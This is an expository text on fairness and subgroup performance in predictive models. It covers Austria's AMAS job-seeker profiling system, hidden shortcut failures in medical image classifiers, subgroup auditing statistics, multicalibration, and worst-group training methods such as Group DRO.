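An agency that wants to reach the people with the worst prospects can improve its predictions or offer help to more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare the benefits of these two options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. In their model, the agency can screen a share α of the population for support, and a share β counts as worst off. The system's value, V, is the share of the worst-off people whom the agency screens. If the agency chose at random, V would equal α. They measure the quality of the predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

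They compare the two options with a prediction-access ratio. For an increase of Δ in either capacity or R², it is

[V(α + Δ, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + Δ) − V(α, β, R²)].

A ratio of 2 with Δ = 0.10 means that screening another 10% of the population reaches twice as many additional worst-off people as raising R² by 0.10. The agency should then add capacity, unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the predictions.

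When outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, the ratio for small improvements is at least one across a wide range of conditions. It holds when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency screens no more people than that. Small improvements in prediction matter most when the agency can predict almost nothing, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough places for the worst-off.

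Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tested this on records of 274,515 German job seekers. Their model predicted how long each would stay unemployed and had an R² of 0.15, which is typical of such systems. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening the quarter of job seekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 56% of these cases, compared with 25% for a random choice. Reaching 75% would have required screening about 40% of job seekers, or about 11% with perfect predictions. At this level of accuracy, increasing the share of job seekers screened generally helped reach more of these cases than an equal increase in R².

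A four-level decision tree, simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper, lowered the value of the system by only 1% to 8% compared with the more complex model. An agency might therefore do better to use the simple model and spend the savings on more caseworkers.

The analysis assumes that offering support to someone who does not need it does no harm beyond its cost. It also treats finding the worst-off as the goal and does not address how much they would gain from help, so it cannot show whether AMAS would have increased the total number of jobs. It suggests, however, that if Austria had wanted to reach the people with the worst prospects, using modestly accurate predictions to justify a smaller budget would have been a bad trade.

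### The ban and the court rulings

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS because it saw no sufficient legal basis for processing the data. The agency appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favour that December. The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which overturned that judgment in December 2023 and sent the case back to the lower court. On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for the agency, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

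The court reasoned that advisers kept full authority and could override the system, so AMAS did not amount to prohibited automated decision-making. However, in the slides from April 2020, AMS told staff that advisers would decide except where an agency rule fixed the classification, as for young people, or where a "prospects check" reached a different result. Advisers may also make little use of their formal authority in a short appointment. Allhutter and colleagues cite a study of a similar system in Poland, where caseworkers hardly ever changed the suggested group. But the Austrian Ombudsman Board reported that advisers tended to judge clients' chances more pessimistically than the software did, so more human discretion might have put more people in the lowest group.

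The victory had little effect on AMAS because the agency had reportedly already deleted the data. The case also concerned data protection, so the courts did not have to decide whether moving support away from group C was fair or even efficient.

No outcome data show that AMAS harmed anyone. The agency began testing it in November 2018, but Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, still described its nationwide introduction as a plan. The social affairs ministry (BMASGK) had promised in a leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), that outside researchers would evaluate the launch. To judge the treatment of group C, the agency would have had to offer programme places at random to some people in that group and see whether they found work more often than the rest of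 the group, because comparing employment rates before and after the launch would not have been enough.

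## Medical image classifiers and the subgroups nobody labelled

The researchers who tested the Austrian model could compare women with men because their data recorded each person's sex. Medical image datasets often lack the details needed for such comparisons. A file may give the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, but not whether a fracture was hard to see or whether the patient had already been treated. *Hidden stratification* means large differences in performance between subgroups that the dataset does not label.

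The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which use many layers of adjustable weights to turn an image's pixels into a probability of disease. Training a network to minimize its average loss can lead it to rely on anything in an image that tends to accompany the label, even something unrelated to the disease.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. Hospitals often take more X-rays after the drain is in, and these also carry the label "pneumothorax".

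*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

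| Pneumothorax cases in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test had a drain, the overall figure mostly describes patients doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can kill but is usually harmless once treated. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness.

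The three figures are not exactly consistent. If all three were calculated with the same X-rays without pneumothorax for comparison, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its direction, which is plausible because a drain is much easier to see than a thin layer of air.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found hidden subgroups unrelated to treatment. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 "cervical" fractures, which occur in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for 38 fractures the radiologist described as subtle.

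Rarity alone does not explain such gaps. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays called MURA, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but a network detected it with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.91 for abnormal images overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of them, yet its AUROC was 0.76. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these images as abnormal, so some of the poor result may come from wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

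Averages can hide similar gaps in speech recognition. Developers often judge a recogniser by its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number spoken. This rate can be low overall but much higher for speakers with a particular accent, and developers won't see the difference unless someone has labelled the recordings by accent. Specialised terms can also form a neglected subgroup. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, cite reviews of medical dictation software that found errors in such terms. These terms barely affect the average, although a single wrong dose may matter more than several harmless substitutions.

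### Underdiagnosis by sex, race, age and insurance

Even when a dataset records which group a patient belongs to, developers may report only the overall result. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, calculated results by group for networks trained on three public collections, with more than 700,000 chest X-rays in total. They concentrated on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the diseases on the dataset's list. The underdiagnosis rate for a subgroup s is

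P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = 0),

where Y = 0 means that the records list a disease and Ŷ = 1 means that the network predicts "no finding". It is the share of ill patients in the subgroup whom the network calls healthy. If a hospital used the network to decide which patients a doctor should see first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

Only one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. In it, underdiagnosis rates were higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The same groups tended to have fewer false alarms, so the network was more likely to label them healthy, not just less accurate for them.

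The pattern for sex and age was similar in a collection from Stanford, but in ChestX-ray14 men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. ChestX-ray14 comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and its test set had very few patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other health systems.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that these gaps could have several causes. One is that illness is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women. If a network can detect from an image that a patient is young, it may correctly give her a higher probability of being healthy. With the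 same threshold for everyone, more young women who are ill will then be labelled healthy.

Another possible cause is that doctors had already underdiagnosed some groups, so the labels were wrong. As with health spending, testing against the same records would not reveal this, and could make a fair network look worse. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill, but the records list only 80 of them. A network that finds all 100 would appear to raise 20 false alarms, while one that repeats the doctors' omissions would appear perfect. The labels also contained ordinary errors, because software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports.

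Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the networks were fair. If the recorded diseases were real, the sick patients whom the network called healthy would have been worse off whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for different rates of illness by reweighting the training data or setting a separate threshold for each group, whereas wrong labels require experts to label the images again.

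Separate thresholds also have problems. The Boston data divide patients into two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic categories and three types of insurance, which makes 180 combinations. Many of these combinations would contain too few patients for a reliable threshold, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that people do not always report their race consistently.

Newer systems still show large gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model trained on images and text. On the Boston data, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. Each subgroup contained more than 25,000 X-rays, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the objection about different rates of illness still applies.

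Some evaluations now also report separate results for images with and without medical devices. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* tested two versions of a chest X-ray program. Without a human reader, they detected 100% and 94.1% of lung opacities in images with devices, and 96.7% and 92.6% in images without. Human readers without the software did worse when devices were present. But a chest drain is not the standard treatment for an opacity, so this result does not show that programs have stopped relying on drains to detect collapsed lungs.

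### A mammography study that found fewer gaps than expected

Comparing patients by one attribute at a time can also suggest the wrong cause for a model's errors. Dense breast tissue makes mammograms harder to read, and it is more common in younger women. A model that raises more false alarms on dense tissue will raise more for younger women, even if its false alarm rate does not vary with age among women with the same breast density.

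Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such effects in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*. They trained a network to distinguish areas of a mammogram that a radiologist had marked for follow-up from normal areas, and tested it on 13,390 image patches from 5,404 patients. They then used logistic regression to predict the network's errors from several characteristics at once, so they could estimate how age, for example, was related to errors while holding race and breast density constant.

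After this adjustment, neither race nor age significantly predicted false alarms, but breast density did. The odds of a false alarm were 2.4 times as high in the second-densest category of tissue as in the least dense, and 3.9 times as high in the densest. The network missed about 7% of abnormal patches overall but 19% of those with architectural distortion, a subtle change in the pattern of the tissue. Black patients did not have significantly more missed patches than White patients.

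Adjustment may not be the main reason the racial gaps disappeared. The unadjusted tests treated 200 resampled versions of the same test data as separate experiments, which can make a trivial difference look certain. The network detected 91.8% of abnormal patches from White patients and 93.1% from Black patients, with overlapping 95% intervals, yet the unadjusted test gave a P value below 0.001. An ordinary comparison of the two percentages gives a P value of about 0.15, so there was little evidence of a gap even before adjustment.

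The study by Woo and colleagues does not contradict the findings on chest X-rays. About 43% of the patches in its data came from Black patients, and the researchers matched normal to abnormal patches by race and density, which made it harder for the network to use either as a shortcut. They also tested patches instead of whole examinations. Only 175 of the test patches showed cancer, too few to show much about which patients' cancers the network would miss.

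### Three ways to look for unlabelled subgroups

The mammography data already included breast density and race, but the chest X-ray data had no labels for chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such unlabelled subgroups, all of which need extra labels only for the test set.

In *schema completion*, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. This is how the radiologist found the missed hip fractures. A professional body could publish a standard list, so that every developer reports the same subgroups. But the method finds only what the experts think to include, and a new treatment may leave marks on images that no existing list covers. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the categories developers have recorded.

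In *error auditing*, an expert looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work, and it revealed the problem with drains even though no one had listed them. But the expert has to recognise the pattern, which is hard when the subgroup is so rare that only a few of its cases appear among the errors.

The third approach is automatic *slice discovery*, in which an algorithm groups similar cases and looks for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version that sorted the pneumothorax images into clusters. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the subgroups in MURA. Even when it succeeds, someone has to look at the images to work out what they have in common.

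### How one slice-discovery algorithm works

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) developed a more elaborate four-step method and tested it on ChestX-ray14 and the Stanford collection.

1. The algorithm runs each X-ray through the classifier and records the output of the layer just before the final prediction. This list of numbers, called an *embedding*, tends to be similar for images that the classifier treats alike.
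2. An extra layer, trained in the same way as the classifier, reduces the embedding to 128 numbers. This preserves the information that affects predictions better than a method that ignores the labels would.
3. The algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters, with separate clusters for X-rays with and without the disease. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, and a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary clusters.
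4. It ranks the clusters by their Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. A pneumothorax to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.3 adds 0.49.

Small clusters can have high scores by chance, so the algorithm resamples each cluster many times and takes the 2.5th percentile of its scores as a cautious estimate. It treats the cluster with the highest estimate as the worst.

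The best and worst clusters contained different proportions of images with chest drains. The researchers also found that the classifier gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This supports the view that the network had learned to recognise the drain itself.

Reliance on drains also helped explain why earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. In the Stanford data, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. A classifier that relies on drains should therefore raise more false alarms among men. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

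This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though a non-significant difference does not prove equality, and balancing the test set does not stop the classifier from relying on drains. The result suggests that adding more women to the training data would be the wrong remedy.

The algorithm's clusters also suggested a new hypothesis, that the classifier had learned to associate cables from heart monitors with atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung fails to expand. Among X-rays without the condition, the cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. Among X-rays with it, they appeared in 50% of the sample from the worst cluster and 99% of the sample from the best. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the cables themselves, and they did not test this explanation as thoroughly as the one about drains.

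Clustering may miss problems that barely affect the embedding. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variations irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences between X-ray machines. If one of these variations still lowers accuracy, the affected images may not form their own cluster. Drains and cables were relatively easy to find because people can see them.

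### Searching patient records for weak spots

Slice discovery is easier to interpret when each case comes with named characteristics. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, developed a method for such data, AFISP. They applied it to their own version of a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, such as diagnoses, age and how the patient was admitted.

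AFISP first estimates the model's expected error for patients with each combination of characteristics. It then finds the worst 5%, 10% or any other share of patients and measures the AUROC among them. The researchers set a minimum of 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model, and found that the worst 10% fell below it. A second algorithm looked for descriptions of these patients that used at most three characteristics each. After statistical tests and a filter that removed small effects, 13 subgroups remained, some of them overlapping.

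| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60,998 | 0.986 |
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

The difficulty of the task may explain part of these gaps. The overall AUROC includes many easy comparisons between very ill patients and fairly healthy ones. Within a subgroup such as sepsis with respiratory failure, everyone is very ill, so it is harder to tell who will deteriorate. But difficulty was not the whole explanation for the worst subgroup, because adding more of its patients to the training data raised its AUROC considerably and also improved the overall figure.

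The researchers compared AFISP with SliceFinder, which checked all 34,716 subgroups definable by one or two characteristics. SliceFinder identified 748 with poor performance, including all 13 that AFISP had found. Many of the 748 described nearly the same patients, so AFISP's shorter list was easier to review. In simulated data with one planted weak subgroup, SliceFinder found it in 94.6% of trials and AFISP in 83.4%. AFISP was much faster with large numbers of characteristics, but an auditor who must not miss a subgroup might still prefer the exhaustive search.

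### Small samples and false gaps

Suppose an audit finds that a model detects 32 of the 40 positive cases in a subgroup, for a sensitivity of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 0.063, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% plus or minus 12 points. The true sensitivity could easily be 70% or 90%. Halving this margin would take four times as many cases. Even 40 positive cases can be hard to collect. If 5% of X-rays show a disease and a subgroup accounts for 5% of those, an auditor needs about 16,000 X-rays to find 40.

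In a real example, the network's sensitivity on the 38 subtle hip fractures was 90.0%, so it missed about four. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 76% to 96%. The network probably does worse on subtle fractures than on others, but how much worse is unclear.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to decide before collecting data how precise a result must be, and to make each relevant subset large enough to give meaningful results. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues, who work for the US Food and Drug Administration, say that a test set may include extra cases from rare subgroups. The extra cases make the subgroup figures more precise, but the overall average then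 has to be reweighted to match the patients the device will serve.

Searching many subgroups also produces false gaps. At the usual 5% significance level, a test will find a gap in about one of every 20 subgroups that have none. An audit of 100 such subgroups would produce about five false gaps, and a search of 34,716 would produce about 1,700.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 100 subgroups, a gap counts only if its P value is below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of reporting any false gap at or below 5%. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Subbaswamy and colleagues used, gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest P value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first P value that exceeds its threshold.

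Another remedy is to search for gaps in one part of the data and test only the most promising candidates in the rest. This also gives a fairer estimate of the size of those gaps, because the subgroup that looks worst in a search probably looks that bad partly by chance (the regressional form of Goodhart's law), and the effect of chance does not carry over to a fresh sample.

Both remedies make real gaps harder to confirm. The following figures are rough estimates for comparing a well-measured overall sensitivity with that of a subgroup that has 40 positive cases and a sensitivity near 80%.

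| Type of audit | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| One subgroup chosen in advance | 12 points |
| 100 subgroups, with Bonferroni correction | 22 points |
| 34,716 subgroups, with Bonferroni correction | 30 points |
| Search in half the data, then test five candidates in the other half | 23 points |

Splitting the data leaves only 20 of the subgroup's positive cases for the final test, so with 100 subgroups it is no better than correcting for multiple comparisons. Splitting helps when the search is very large, if the search of the first half finds the right candidates. The smallest gap can be detected when the subgroup is chosen in advance for a good clinical reason, which is a strong argument for listing the obvious subgroups before starting an automatic search.

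Test data also become less reliable with reuse. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using a test set only once, on a finished system, because a system adjusted to do well on particular test data no longer gets a realistic score on them. If a developer finds a weak subgroup, retrains the model and tests it on the same cases, the model may have improved only on those cases.

A model's results at one hospital may not hold at another. The opinion article *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-disease model whose subgroup gaps were fairly small where it was developed but substantially larger at a clinic in Colombia. A hospital that adopts a model therefore needs to check how it performs on the important subgroups among its own patients.

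### Multicalibration and its limits

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a gap completely. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of disease for each of 400 patients. The patients fall into four groups of 100, and the table shows how many in each group are ill.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Older | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
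| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The prediction of 20% is correct on average for women, men, younger patients and older patients. But it is ten percentage points too low for younger women and older men, and ten too high for younger men and older women.

*Multicalibration* requires predictions to be right on average within every subgroup in a large collection, including overlapping ones. The model's builders choose the collection C and divide the predictions into bands, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. If f(X) is the prediction for a patient with characteristics X, and Y is 1 if the records show the disease and 0 if not, the model is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if

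|E[Y − f(X) | X is in S and f(X) is in band b]| ≤ α

for every subgroup S in C and every band b. The requirement usually leaves out combinations of subgroup and band that contain less than some minimum share of patients, γ, because there would be too few cases to check.

A simple algorithm can reach this standard. It searches for a combination where the average error is larger than α, shifts the predictions there by that error, and then searches again. Suppose a combination contains a share q of all patients, and their predictions are too low by δ on average. Raising them by δ reduces the model's mean squared error by exactly qδ². Every correction therefore lowers the mean squared error by more than γα², even though the subgroups overlap. Since this error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, the algorithm must stop after fewer than 1/(γα²) corrections.

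In the example, if C includes the four combinations of age and sex, the algorithm changes the predictions to 30% for younger women and older men, and 10% for the others. C can also include subgroups that are not demographic, such as X-rays without a chest drain, if a program can detect drains.

The guarantee covers only the subgroups in C, so someone still has to think of drains or find them by slice discovery. Its reliability also depends on the data, and a larger C needs more data to avoid corrections based on chance. The guarantee doesn't ensure that a model can tell ill patients from healthy ones. A model that gives everyone in a subgroup the subgroup's average risk can be perfectly calibrated for that subgroup and still be useless for deciding which members need treatment. Making the model better at telling patients apart may require new data or retraining for the worst group.

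Multicalibration also cannot correct wrong labels, because Y is whatever the records show. If 20% of the patients in a subgroup have a disease but doctors diagnosed it in only 12%, a multicalibrated model will predict an average risk of about 12%. Like the health spending score, it will look accurate when compared with the records.

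## Classifiers trained for average accuracy and the groups they fail

A developer who knows that a model serves one group badly can change its training instead of adjusting its predictions afterwards. Researchers usually test such changes on public benchmarks where the weak group is known in advance. The best known is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with deliberately skewed backgrounds. The task doesn't affect anyone's welfare, but it shows how training on average loss fails a group and how much each remedy helps.

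### A bird classifier that relied on the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.

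| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Chest drains are the same kind of shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

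Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way, and it classified every training image correctly. On new images in the same proportions, it was 97.3% accurate overall but only 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four groups, where random guessing would give 50%. The same thing happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train networks to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

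A network can classify every rare training image correctly and still fail on new ones. A simulation by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, suggests how this happens. They gave a simple classifier one feature that always indicated the right class, a shortcut feature that was usually right and faster to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. When trained on average loss, the classifier used the shortcut for the common cases and memorised the rare ones by their noise. The reliable feature alone would have separated the classes almost perfectly, but once the shortcut and the noise had removed the training error, further training did little to make the classifier use it.

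### The worst-group objective

Let L_g(θ) be the mean loss on group g for a model with parameters θ, and let p_g be the group's share of the data. Average-loss training minimises Σ p_g L_g(θ), so the 56 waterbirds on land carry a weight of about 1.2%. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

This is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO. A maximum over groups is awkward to optimise directly because it jumps from one group to another. But take any weights q_g that are at least zero and add up to one. The weighted mean Σ q_g L_g(θ) can never exceed the largest group loss, and it equals the largest loss when all the weight is on that group. The problem is therefore the same as

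min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ).

Training alternates between the two parts. First it raises the weights of groups with high losses,

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h),

where η sets how fast the weights move. It then takes an ordinary training step on the reweighted loss. In practice each step uses a small sample of the data. Sagawa and colleagues found that shifting the weights gradually was more stable than an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group each time.

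Suppose again that a model must output a single number, with one group at +1, another at −1, and squared distance as the loss. If the first group makes up 95% of the data, minimizing the average loss gives 0.9. The loss is then 0.01 for the large group and 3.61 for the small one.

Suppose worst-group training starts at 0.9, with equal weights and η = 0.5. It multiplies the large group's weight by e^0.005, or about 1.005, and the small group's by e^1.805, or about 6.08. Dividing the results by their sum gives weights of 0.14 and 0.86. The slopes of the two losses at 0.9 are −0.2 and 3.8, so the weighted slope is about 3.23. With a step size of 0.1, the model moves to about 0.58, which raises the large group's loss to 0.18 and lowers the small group's to 2.49.

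The worst-group solution is 0, where both losses are 1, but it raises the mean loss from 0.19 to 1. The increase is this large because the model has only one number and the groups need opposite values. A bird classifier can avoid this tradeoff more easily, because a network that relies on the bird itself can work well for all four groups.

### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Changing the objective alone did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group training with default settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as average-loss training. The network had memorised the training images, so every group's training loss was close to zero and reweighting the groups left almost no loss to reduce.

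Strong *regularisation*, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, helped. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tried penalising large parameter values 10,000 times as strongly as usual and, separately, stopping training after one pass through the data instead of 300.

| Waterbirds, accuracy on new images | Average-loss training: average | Average-loss training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
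|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation had opposite effects on the two methods. When the network could not memorise every example, average-loss training lost accuracy on the rare birds. With early stopping, it did little better than classifying by background alone. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so its network had to learn features that worked for all four groups. The paper describes the two methods as similar under default settings, which is true of CelebA but hardly of Waterbirds, where Group DRO was already 17 points better on the worst group.

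Memorisation still affects small groups more. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with one point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

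### Balancing the data instead

Developers can also balance the groups before training. *Reweighting* makes each group count equally, for example by drawing from each with the same probability. *Subsampling* discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, less than 5% of the data.

Idrissi and colleagues found that discarding 95% of a dataset to balance its groups worked about as well as reweighting or Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1% with subsampling, 87.6% with reweighting and 87.1% with Group DRO, and these differences are within the variation between runs. The averages across four datasets were, in the same order, 78.8%, 78.4% and 80.5%. Subsampling was about seven times as fast as Group DRO. In a balanced sample, the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Reweighting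 has the same aim, but it shows the network the same 56 images repeatedly. In the simulation, reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment.

The exception was MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts". Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, more than eight points above the next best method. In the original experiments, it reached a similar 77.7%, while reweighting by group size did slightly worse than average-loss training (64.8% against 66.4%).

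Weighting groups by size assumes that groups are harder in proportion to how small they are. Group DRO instead adjusts its weights according to each group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as in the example with a single number), some fixed set of weights gives the solution with the lowest worst-group loss, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a small example they give, the lowest achievable worst-group loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to 1.0.

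### Groups that nobody has labelled

All of these methods except plain average-loss training require labels showing which group each training image belongs to. Liu and colleagues introduced *Just Train Twice* in 2021 to avoid needing these labels. Developers first train an ordinary model for a short time, assuming it will mostly learn shortcuts. They then train a second model on data in which each image the first model misclassified appears many times.

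If the first model followed the background exactly, it would misclassify only the 240 Waterbirds images with a mismatched background. Twenty copies of each would make up just over half of the second training set. The method resembles error auditing, except that a training procedure replaces the expert who looks for a pattern.

Another approach, *deep feature reweighting*, freezes all but the last layer of an ordinarily trained network and refits that layer on a held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. The earlier layers of an image network turn each picture into a list of features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. Ordinary training often produces features that describe both the bird and the background but leaves the last layer relying too much on the background. Refitting only that layer takes far less computation than retraining the whole network, and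 only the held-out images need group labels.

Some researchers reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found instead that the benefit depended on the balance of the held-out set. Refitting brought no improvement when that set had the same group proportions as the training data. The team had first suspected that training squeezes the features of each class together, so that images not used in training would give a better last layer, but their measurements did not support this.

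Variants that seem to need no group labels balance the groups indirectly. One, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out image by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the ordinary model gives to the correct class and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an image at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9. The rare combinations tend to have low probabilities, so they gain weight without anyone identifying them.

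### Results with and without group labels

A table in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists which methods use group labels and at what stage. A *validation set* is a separate set of examples that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
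| Average-loss training | No | No | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | No | Not given | 40.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes, to choose settings | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | Yes, also to refit the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| SAGE | No | No | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Deep feature reweighting does about as well as Group DRO and needs labels on far fewer images, so it is more practical for most developers. SAGE, proposed by Luo and colleagues, sorts the training images into clusters and fine-tunes an image generator to produce more examples of the rare ones. It also generates a balanced set for refitting the classifier's last layer. Its results without any group labels are impressive, but the generator was already trained on a large outside collection of images, an advantage many of the other methods lack.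 SAGE may also work less well for shortcuts that are less visible than a background.

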